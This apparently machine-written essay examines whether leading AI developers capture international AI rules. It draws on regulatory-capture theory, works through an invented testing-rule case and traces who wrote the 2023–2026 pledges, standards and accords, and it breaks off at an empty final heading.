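# Capture of International AI Rules by the Leading AI Developers

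## The leading AI developers and the international rules that apply to them

Regulatory capture happens when firms steer the rules that govern them away from the public interest and towards their own. In artificial intelligence, the concern is about a handful of companies, most of them American, that build the most capable systems and also help write the international rules for them. Critics say these rules could protect the companies from competitors, while several of the companies say the technology is dangerous and needs rules. Both may be right about the same rule, so a company's support for it is weak evidence of capture.

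Capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones. Weakening capture removes or softens duties on the firms concerned, as when a compulsory safety test becomes optional. Exclusionary capture keeps or adds duties because they hurt rivals more than the firms that want them. For example, the safety test might stay compulsory at a price that only the largest companies can comfortably pay.

### The companies

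A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The argument centres on OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. All six are incumbents, meaning firms already established in a market, rather than challengers trying to enter or catch up. Some of the sharpest disagreements about regulation are between these companies, and they do not form a bloc.

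The challengers include Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France, smaller laboratories that sell mainly to businesses and governments. Some challengers, including Mistral, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer cannot recall such a model or monitor how people use it, so a duty to monitor users may inconvenience companies that keep their models on their own servers but nearly prohibit open-weight releases.

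Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are a different kind of challenger. Many of their models are open-weight, they answer first to the Chinese government, and American export controls restrict the chips they can buy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". A Chinese lab could fairly consider these two aims together and might raise the ladder-pulling objection, that leaders impose rules on latecomers which they did not face while rising.

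Chip makers want something different from either camp. Nvidia designs the processors on which most AI companies train their models, and it sells to incumbents and challengers alike. It benefits from having many buyers who all want more chips. A rule that slowed training would cut its orders, and if only three laboratories survived a rule, they would be in a strong position to bargain with Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that talk of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He may well believe this, but it also suits his company's commercial interests.

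Whether investors gain or lose from AI rules depends on what they own. Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into Anthropic, and Microsoft has put billions into OpenAI, so all three gain when a frontier developer's position becomes more secure. A venture capital fund with stakes in dozens of young companies stands to lose from any rule that is expensive for such companies. The people who accuse the leading developers of capture often have money at stake as well, which matters when weighing testimony.

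### Six kinds of international rule

No single body makes international AI rules. At least six kinds of rules apply to AI companies in more than one country, and they differ in who writes them, whom they bind and how easy they are to change.

The most formal type of international rule is the treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Companies do not join the convention, so they take on duties only through the measures each member state adopts domestically. The convention covers public authorities directly and gives each state some choice over how to deal with private firms.

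In October 2023 the G7 group of rich democracies published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which carries no penalties. It lists eleven actions that governments ask developers of advanced AI to take, such as testing models before release and reporting publicly on their limits.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as Cohere, Mistral and the Chinese firm Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework listing the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks within limits it sets for itself.

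Technical standards get less public attention. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including who is responsible, how to assess risks and what records to keep. An auditor can certify that a company follows the standard. Certification is voluntary unless a law or a large customer's contract requires it.

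Governments also run institutes that test AI models. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to compare their methods. The network cannot legislate, but a testing method its members share is an obvious one for legislators to copy.

A national or regional law can bind firms abroad. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are, so it is effectively an international rule for companies that want European customers. Its heaviest duties depend on a threshold, the level of computing power, revenue or capability above which a rule applies. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Fines for the developers of such models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15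 million, whichever is higher.

Wording from one of these kinds of rules can end up in another. In September 2026, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI firms had signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the administration was already considering whether to make it legally binding. A company that helps write a pledge may therefore be helping to write a later law, at a stage when few outsiders are paying attention.

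### The capture argument

The case that leading developers will capture these rules is a chain of four claims:

1. The leading firms hold the expertise and the money that rule-making needs.
2. They use both to shape the rules.
3. The rules then burden rivals more than they burden the leaders.
4. International rules are hard to amend, so the advantage lasts.

If all four claims hold, the leaders gain a moat, a lasting barrier that protects a firm from competitors. Because this barrier is a legal one, competitors can't overcome it by making a better product. Strictly, this is the argument for exclusionary capture. For weakening capture, the third claim is replaced by a simpler one, that the rules require less of the leaders than the public interest does.

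The first claim looks strong, because much of the relevant knowledge concerns models that outsiders have never used. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to set up an emergency review group. They learned of the attack when the company chose to tell them. Rule-making may also depend on developers for money. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory organisation to test powerful models. Such a body is run or funded by an industry and sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a public supervisor. Hassabis wrote that its funding would "likely mostly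 come from industry".

Still, governments can hire experts, and Britain has employed its own model testers since 2023. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, also narrow the gap in knowledge. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some, though for now the company decides whom to let in.

The evidence for the second claim is suggestive and mostly concerns the weakening of rules. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, raised concerns about a proposed national AI regulator in a call with President Donald Trump in mid-August. Constantin describes the call as part of a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after industry contact. The sequence does not establish that the contact caused the changes, and Trump may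 not have needed much persuading. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that in September he promised to "never stifle" a technology he expects to outdo the industrial revolution.

Companies' attempts to influence the rules can also backfire. By June 2026, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation agenda were calling his improvised controls worse than anything his predecessor had proposed, according to Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026). Companies that want opposite things may cancel out each other's influence. Officials can also set up a firewall, which is a set of rules that limit their contact with an industry that has an interest in the outcome and make that contact public.

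The third claim rests largely on fixed compliance costs, which are no lower for smaller firms. Suppose an annual audit costs $5 million. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 25% for one that takes in $20 million. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made a version of this point against Amodei's proposals for legislation, which he called "regulatory capture". In the post that VandeHei and Allen quote, Sacks described the proposed duties as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs whose product is a single family of models. If the duties apply to each model separately, the cost depends on how many models a business must put through the process, so businesses that customise many small models would pay repeatedly. Licensing, which forbids an activity until an authority has approved it, would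 add delay to the expense.

The standard way to protect small firms from compliance burdens is to set a threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from their main requirements. Amodei cites them as proof that rules can spare small firms, but Lawfare, a legal analysis site, notes that startups dispute whether the exemptions work in practice. The exemptions also reduce safety, since small models that anyone can download and alter carry risks of their own. Automation might shrink the burden too. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that future AI systems will plausibly do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. If so, the $5 million audit may become cheaper. But a challenger might then be paying a competitor for the AI that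 does its compliance work, and cheaper paperwork would not shorten a compulsory waiting period.

How far the fourth claim holds depends on the kind of rule. An amendment to the Council of Europe convention takes effect only when every party has accepted it, while a company can abandon a summit pledge on its own. The AI Act falls between the two, because the European Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ threshold without reopening the whole law. If nobody adjusts such a threshold, it starts to apply to the firms behind the leaders too as chips improve and training runs grow. Even a durable rule does not guarantee the leaders a durable advantage, because a rival may overtake them anyway or train its models where the rule does not apply.

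Any one of the four links can fail while the others hold, so anyone judging a rule has to test each link separately. Drafting records and lobbying files provide evidence on the first two, and compliance budgets provide evidence on the third. The best evidence on the fourth comes from older industries, where the rules have had decades to strengthen or weaken.

### The position in late 2026

Several leading developers are now asking for binding rules, which other firms and the US president are resisting. On 30 November Amodei set out principles for federal legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and limits on the pace of development. The same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham,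 for a global pact on human control. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Huang and Zuckerberg play down the danger, while Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wants guardrails but has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies treat the leaders' warnings as overblown or self-serving. Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The autumn's appeals had produced no new federal law by the start of December. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but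 any bill they pass will have to survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

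## How to tell capture from ordinary influence

Companies lobby on nearly every rule that affects them, and much of this lobbying is harmless or even useful. For example, a developer may be right when it tells a regulator that a proposed safety test doesn't work. Capture is narrower than influence, and economists and political scientists have spent more than fifty years trying to separate the two. Early theories give reasons to expect capture. Later theories set out what an accuser would have to show, and most accusations fall well short of that standard.

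### Why a small industry beats a large public

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually acquire the rules that govern them, and that those rules work mainly for the industries' benefit. Only a government can compel people, he reasoned, and an industry could use that power to get cash subsidies. But new firms would then enter and share the money, so a rule that keeps them out is worth more to existing firms. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

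The public loses these contests largely because each person has little at stake. By Stigler's figures, American quotas on imported oil cost the country at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 a person. Hardly anyone studies oil policy to save $25, while a refiner with millions at stake will pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions. Voters also choose representatives on many issues at once, so they can't vote against the quota alone. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten well-funded enemies and gets little thanks. Stigler conjectured that concentrated industries do best, because a few large firms can organise a campaign more easily than thousands of small ones that would each like the others to pay. Frontier AI, with about half a dozen leading companies, is a concentrated industry of this kind.

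Stigler's evidence only partly supported his thesis. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul business from the railways. Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where rail journeys were longer (so trucks competed less) and where the roads were better. The first two patterns suggest interest-group influence, but a state that simply wanted to protect its roads would also allow heavier trucks on better ones. His evidence on which occupations obtained licensing laws was even weaker, and more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant.

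One of his findings doesn't fit well with the complaint about AI. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. Those small refiners were already in business, so the finding doesn't suggest that rules would also help new entrants. Still, it's a reason not to assume that rules always favour the biggest firms.

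### Sincere allies

Stigler's account leaves out people who want a rule for its own sake. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, added them in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. In Lee's retelling, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, bootleggers favoured a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because legal drink competed with their moonshine, while Baptists favoured it because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. The bootleggers' money alone might not have won the ban, since few politicians could defend a law meant to protect moonshine sales. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued more generally that social regulation lasts when two very different groups both demand it.

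R Street, an American free-market think tank, applies the story to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere but argues that the result is the same as if industry had lobbied alone. It says competition gives the incumbents a reason to want protection. Five or six companies have traded the lead at the frontier, and quality-adjusted prices for generative models have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

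R Street may well be right about the motive, but it offers no case in which a developer obtained a particular clause that moved a rule away from the public interest. The story of the bootleggers and Baptists has a similar gap. If the Baptists would have won the ban on their own, the bootleggers benefited from it without causing it, and the fact that both groups supported the ban doesn't show whether that happened.

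### What an accuser has to show

The most careful attempt to close that gap comes from Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Their definition of capture is stricter than the usual one, because the industry must steer the rules consistently or repeatedly, and by its own intent and action. Anyone alleging it should then provide three things:

1. An account of the public interest that is specific enough for evidence or argument to defeat it.
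2. A shift in the policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Accusers usually skip the third requirement. Stigler thought researchers should infer a law's purpose from its actual effects, so that whoever gained must have been the intended winner. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's reply that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. People also easily overread documents. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the new railway commission, because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". His famous letter proves only that a lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture, though scholars have cited it ever since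 as proof that the railways captured the commission.

*Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in the same book, lists other reasons why a decision might match an industry's wishes. Officials may have had good reason to give some firms' circumstances more weight, or the interests of the industry and the public may have coincided on that point.

The first requirement is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* concludes that this disagreement has kept scholars from finding an objective way to identify capture. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using statutes passed by an elected legislature as the standard. That helps within one country, but an international body has no such legislature above it. The nearest substitute is the purpose that governments wrote into the body's mandate, and companies may have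 helped write that too.

Whether a law looks like capture can also depend on what it is compared with. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how California's legislators, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders, hurried through a privacy law in 2018 to head off a stricter ballot measure that they feared voters would approve. The law gave Californians more privacy than they would have had with no law, but it may have given them less than the ballot measure would have. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to say which comparison they are making and why.

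Proof of intent is rare. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board is the U.S. case that comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they call proof of industry action and intent elusive. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture and argue that false alarms are the more common error. The standard suits someone who wants to accuse a company or discredit a rule, but someone designing a new rule can reasonably act on much less evidence, just as a bank locks its vault without proof that anyone plans to rob it.

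Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, and weak when industry influence has reduced the rule's benefits but the public is still better off with it than without it. (Weak capture is different from "weakening capture", a term that refers to the direction of capture rather than its severity.) They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. Repealing a weakly captured rule because industry influenced it would leave the public worse off.

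### What changes above the nation state

The voters Stigler described take little interest in regulation, but they do elect the people who make the rules. International rules often come from committees that few voters have heard of. In *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009), Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods traced whether such rules are captured to two conditions. The first is whether the forum is closed and secretive or open to many participants and subject to review. The second is demand, meaning whether anyone beyond the regulated firms keeps pressing for a different rule.

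They expected capture where the forum is closed and demand is narrow, and capture softened by concessions where the forum is closed but demand is broad. Industry can also capture an open forum when demand is narrow. A consultation that anyone may answer does little good if only companies can spare the staff to answer it. Broad demand needs people who know that the existing rule is failing them, someone to organise them and a workable alternative to ask for.

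By this account, publishing drafts of an AI standard helps, but someone may also have to pay for consumer groups, academics and small firms to read them. The theory gives reason to expect capture but does not show that it has occurred in any particular forum. Kevin Young, for instance, studied bank lobbying and found that close access to international regulators often did not give banks influence.

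In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed firms about privately set international accounting and product standards and found that wealth and market size did not determine which firms got their way. Firms did well when their national system gave them early information and a single voice abroad. European firms had this advantage in product standards, where one national body typically gathers a country's views and presents them internationally. American firms dealt with many competing standards bodies and often got involved late. Firms that lose then pay to switch to a standard that other firms' products already meet.

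An early start of this kind isn't capture by itself. The winning standard may serve the public well, and the losers may have lost because they were disorganised. But the firms that arrived first may have settled a draft's scope and definitions before it opened for comment. Comparing the public draft with the final text would miss that influence, so an investigator should also examine how the public draft was written.

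### Information and shared outlook

Companies sometimes influence rules without applying pressure, because officials ask for their advice. Dickinson, who favours relying on existing general law over writing new rules for AI, says that officials may lack technical staff, and that even with good staff they won't know how companies tune and deploy their systems, because that information is internal. So they ask the leading firms, which tend to recommend their own internal practices as the standard for everyone. A competitor that builds its systems differently may then struggle to comply, even if its products are just as safe.

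A leader's method may also be the best one available, particularly if nobody else has tried to solve the problem. A fair test is whether the rule accepts another method that achieves the same level of safety. If it does, basing the rule on the leader's practice disadvantages rivals much less.

Officials can also absorb an industry's way of thinking through repeated contact, shared vocabulary and shared assumptions, often without noticing. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss require the same proof for it as for other kinds of capture, including deliberate effort by the firms. That seems too strict here. Officials who spend years alongside developers may come to share their sense of which risks are serious without any developer having planned it, and the resulting rule would be just as skewed. Carpenter and Moss wouldn't call this capture, but people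 who design institutions should still guard against it.

Thomas Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, by which he means powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson draws on him for three features that leave the field exposed: innovation is fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Metcalf also notes that surveys find 62–79% of the public in favour of regulating AI, which looks like broad demand in Mattli and Woods's terms. But people who want regulation in general rarely have a view on details such as who may be on a list of approved evaluators, and capture happens in those details. Metcalf's three features are good reasons to examine an AI safety rule closely, but they would be equally true if nobody had captured the rule.

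### Weakening and exclusion need separate evidence

Carpenter and Moss call weakening capture "corrosive" and exclusionary capture "entry-barrier" capture. Stigler's generation worried almost entirely about exclusion, but most of the alarm in recent decades has been about weakening. For example, two American bank regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

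Capture that weakens a rule and capture that excludes rivals require different evidence. A reduced duty or an inactive enforcer suggests weakening, while a case for exclusion has to compare the rule's burden on rivals with its burden on the firms that wanted it. Mark Zuckerberg's reported call to President Trump about a proposed AI regulator would be evidence only of weakening, even if it changed the policy. Removing a duty for everyone usually helps challengers too, which counts against exclusion. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by the research group AIAL, found 249 instances of patterns of corporate influence in 100 news articles, but such a total can't show in which direction a given rule changed.

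The two kinds of capture also call for different remedies. A rule that shuts out rivals may need lighter or differently designed duties, while a rule that has been weakened needs stronger ones. A government that sees heavy lobbying and assumes the aim is to shut out rivals may loosen a rule that the lobbyists themselves wanted weakened.

A company might win an exemption for its own products while keeping the full duty on everyone else's. The exemption and the duty are still separate clauses, and each needs its own evidence of capture.

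### Why a firm's support settles little

A developer might back a safety rule because it believes the danger is real, or because it fears a harsher rule later. It might already pay for the safety work and resent competitors who don't, or it might want to keep those competitors out of the market. All four motives can lead to the same public statement, and a company can have several at once.

The third is the hardest to classify. Suppose a company spends heavily on testing, and a rival skips it and charges less. A rule that makes both of them test benefits the first company by raising its rival's costs, but it is still a good rule because it also benefits the public by removing a reward for carelessness.

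Unequal costs don't prove capture either. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules with real benefits for health or safety can still reduce competition. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large established companies manage it far better than small ones. A critic may fairly argue that the proof should be cheaper, but that wouldn't show that drug companies corrupted the requirement. Similarly, a company's opposition doesn't make a rule good, because companies also oppose badly written rules.

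### Six questions, tried on an invented rule

These theories reduce to six questions that someone can put to an actual text:

1. Who drafted it?
2. Did the text move towards a firm's request?
3. Who bears the cost?
4. Who is shut out?
5. Would the public case stand without the firm's support?
6. Can the rule be revised?

The first two concern what the firms did and whether it worked. The third and fourth test for exclusion. The fifth gives the account of the public interest, and the sixth concerns how long any damage would last.

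In an invented case, an international AI body forbids companies to release any model above a computing threshold until an approved evaluator has tested it for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons. The first draft let any accredited laboratory do the testing and also covered models that a company uses only internally. Northgate, a leading developer, commented on the draft. In the final version, evaluators must already have tested three frontier models, and the rule covers only public releases.

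Suppose the body's staff wrote the text, but two of the five drafters were on loan from Northgate. This shows little more than that Northgate had an opportunity to influence the text. The evidence of capture would be stronger if those two had written the clauses that later changed.

Both changes match Northgate's requests. But suppose the minutes show that a government testing institute had asked for experienced evaluators two months earlier, after an inexperienced laboratory missed a serious flaw. The body might then have added the experience requirement even if Northgate had not asked for it. Nobody else asked for the exemption for internal models, and the staff's explanatory note repeats Northgate's reasoning. The evidence that Northgate caused the change is therefore much stronger for the exemption than for the experience requirement.

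The cost question is how much more each developer must spend because of the rule. If the rule requires a $2 million test and Northgate already buys a similar one for each model, the rule adds almost nothing to its spending. A challenger that has never bought one must spend the full $2 million. That is a real disadvantage for the challenger, though Northgate was already paying the same amount voluntarily.

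A testing requirement can exclude even companies that can afford the test. Suppose only three evaluators meet the experience requirement, and the leading developers have booked them for the next eight months. A challenger could not launch during that time. New evaluators could not fill the gap, because they need experience with frontier models to get approval, and they need approval to get the work that would give them that experience.

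We can answer the fifth question by considering whether each provision would still be justified if Northgate had said nothing. The testing duty clearly would be, because biosecurity researchers with no stake in any AI company could make the case for it. The experience requirement would be only partly justified. Evaluators do need to be competent, but a practical examination would show competence without limiting the market to three firms. The exemption would be hard to justify, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and employees can misuse one. Northgate argued that testing every internal version would slow its safety research, which might justify a lighter test for internal models but would hardly justify exempting them.

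The answer to the last question affects how much to worry, though it isn't evidence about capture. If the body's staff can change the approval criteria themselves, they could end the shortage of evaluators within months. If every member state has to agree, Northgate needs only one friendly government to block a change.

The verdict should differ by clause. The testing duty looks sound. The experience requirement shuts out rivals, but the evidence that Northgate caused it is poor, and the body can replace it with an examination without accusing anyone. The exemption is the best candidate for capture, specifically weakening capture, so the remedy is to restore the missing duty. Even there, Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that Northgate knew it was pushing the rule away from the public interest, such as an internal memo in which the company conceded that unreleased models were dangerous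 enough to need testing.

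## Finding out who wrote the voluntary commitments and standards

The invented Northgate case came with minutes, drafts and a staff note. Governments rarely publish any of these for a voluntary pledge, so an investigator has to work out its authorship from other evidence:

1. Compare the final text with policies that companies had already published.
2. List who was in the room while the wording was open, and in what role.
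3. Find out who could refuse a clause, because a party with a veto can shape a text without drafting a word of it.

Similarities between a pledge and a company's policy are easy to overinterpret. Nearly everyone who writes about AI safety mentions testing, so both documents may mention it without being related. A shared unusual term, or an exemption that fits one firm's product, is better evidence of a connection. Even then, the company and the government may both have borrowed from someone else.

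### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. Some described what signatories already did. OpenAI, for example, had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 in search of flaws (red-teaming) and had published an account of the model's dangers that March. The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they didn't require any company to change an existing product.

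The security promise is the best clue to how the drafting worked. Companies promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased" model weights, the trained parameters that make a model work. Three days earlier, Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model for anyone to download, so it could hardly have agreed to keep all weights secret. Such a qualifier is to be expected when any company can refuse to sign, but its presence doesn't show that Meta asked for it, since officials may have seen the problem coming.

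Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* describes this as the second such agreement the Biden administration negotiated with developers. Many of the commitments resembled the first group's. These companies could refuse to sign, but they had much less chance to influence the wording.

### From the White House to the G7

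The White House said in July that it had consulted twenty governments about the commitments. One was Japan, which chaired the G7 that year and led its Hiroshima Process. The G7 published its code of conduct on 30 October, 101 days after the White House event. The code contains a counterpart to each of the eight American commitments.

| White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
|---|---|
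| Red-team models before release | Action 1: find and reduce risks throughout development |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | Action 2: find and fix flaws after release |
| Report capabilities and limits | Action 3: the same |
| Share information about risks | Action 4: the same |
| Secure unreleased model weights | Action 6: invest in security controls |
| Label AI-made audio and images | Action 7: help users identify AI-made content |
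| Research the risks to society | Action 8: the same |
| Apply AI to society's great problems | Action 9: the same |
| No counterpart | Action 5: adopt and disclose risk-management policies |
| No counterpart | Action 10: promote international technical standards |
| No counterpart | Action 11: protect personal data and intellectual property |

Governments kept every topic that seven American firms had accepted and added three, the last of which was intellectual property. Companies that had trained models on books and web pages without permission had good reason to avoid that subject, but the G7 could include it because it didn't need their signatures. This suggests that the firms' power to refuse had affected the July text. Officials may still have kept the eight shared topics on their merits.

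Companies had a larger role at the next stage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, built a reporting scheme for the code, tested a draft questionnaire on developers in 2024 and opened the scheme in February 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the firms that contributed to the scheme and promised to take part. Participants describe their own practices, and the OECD does not audit their answers. The questionnaire largely determines what the code means in practice, so tracing authorship also involves finding out who shaped the questions.

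### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Guest lists are easy to get but also easy to misread, because they don't show who had a vote. The British government's list for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 named about forty companies and industry groups, including the leading labs but also Mistral, Cohere, Alibaba and Tencent. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and others complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the people AI affects most. Only 28 governments and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, and the invited companies had no vote on it.

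A British government paper published five days before the summit is more revealing. The first of its nine headings on good practice for developers was "responsible capability scaling". In September Anthropic had published its "responsible scaling policy", which ties stricter safeguards to more capable models. The similar wording is strong evidence of a link, but Anthropic wasn't the only source, because a small non-profit evaluator, now called METR, had helped to develop the idea.

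The same idea underlies the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024. Three of the signatories had already published policies of this kind:

- Anthropic's policy of September 2023 set out rising safety levels and a promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind a model's abilities.
- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), from December, graded dangers on a four-step scale. The company would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower.
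- Google DeepMind's framework defined "critical capability levels", at which a model would need extra protection. It appeared on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul pledge.

The Seoul text follows the same pattern of thresholds, tests and safeguards, so the three firms had done much of the work before they signed, while the other thirteen had to write a policy. This seems to have given the leaders a small advantage at most, because the other firms could make their policies as simple as they liked, and several missed the February 2025 deadline without penalty.

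Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". Meta, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu all had to accept the wording, and they would probably not have agreed on a common limit. By changing its thresholds, a company can change what its pledge requires without rewording the pledge. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it might release even a model of "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Safety experts disagreed about the revision, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

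If there was capture at Seoul, it was the kind that weakens rules. The case for this depends on what the pledge is compared with. A common limit set by governments would have required more of the sixteen companies, but without the pledge most of them would have promised nothing.

### Seats and votes in the standards committees

Formal standards are easier to trace, because the committees that write them have members, ballots and numbered drafts. The committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. Its members are national standards bodies, so no company has a vote. Roughly forty members can vote, and about two dozen only observe. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the voting members that cast a vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative, so no single country can block a clause.

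Companies have more influence before the ballot, when experts nominated by national bodies write the drafts. Many of those experts work for companies that can spare their time. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the committee among those OpenAI takes part in. It also mentions the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI helped to found, and a consortium led by the American standards agency NIST. Nationality is a poor guide to whom an expert works for. The committee's first chair worked for the Chinese company Huawei, while the American standards institute ran the committee's secretariat.

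In Europe, the joint committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 writes standards to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The EU code for general-purpose AI came from a separate process. National bodies vote on the committee's standards too, with votes weighted partly by population. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 people on the committee and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% for civil society groups. The count shows who had the staff to attend but not who wrote a given clause, and the corporate share includes European manufacturers, which may want different things from American AI developers.

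Some consumer and trade union organisations receive EU money to take part, though they can't vote. The European Commission can also reject a finished standard. Companies that follow a standard are legally presumed to comply with the Act only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Seoul commitments had no equivalent check.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

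Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Neither Cohere nor Mistral signed. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

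1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) points out that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. It allows that laws might follow, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei telling reporters that the accord was only "a start".

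Of the documents published by signatories, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June blueprint for federal law, may be the most similar to the accord. The blueprint proposes compulsory reports of serious incidents. In a passage quoted by longform.social, it also proposes that large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with "frontier safety requirements". The accord's auditor, by contrast, judges whether a company's own controls are working. The accord is therefore weaker on auditing than what OpenAI had publicly requested four months earlier, so it is unlikely that OpenAI simply got its own draft adopted.

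The softening may have come from a more reluctant signatory or from Trump, who told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord may be based on financial oversight rather than an AI policy. Banks and other large companies have long used a similar arrangement for their finances, with internal controls, internal audit, external audit and a board committee. Outside audits had also appeared in state and federal bills. With this many possible sources, no one can identify the author from the wording alone.

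### A testing body with an author's name on it

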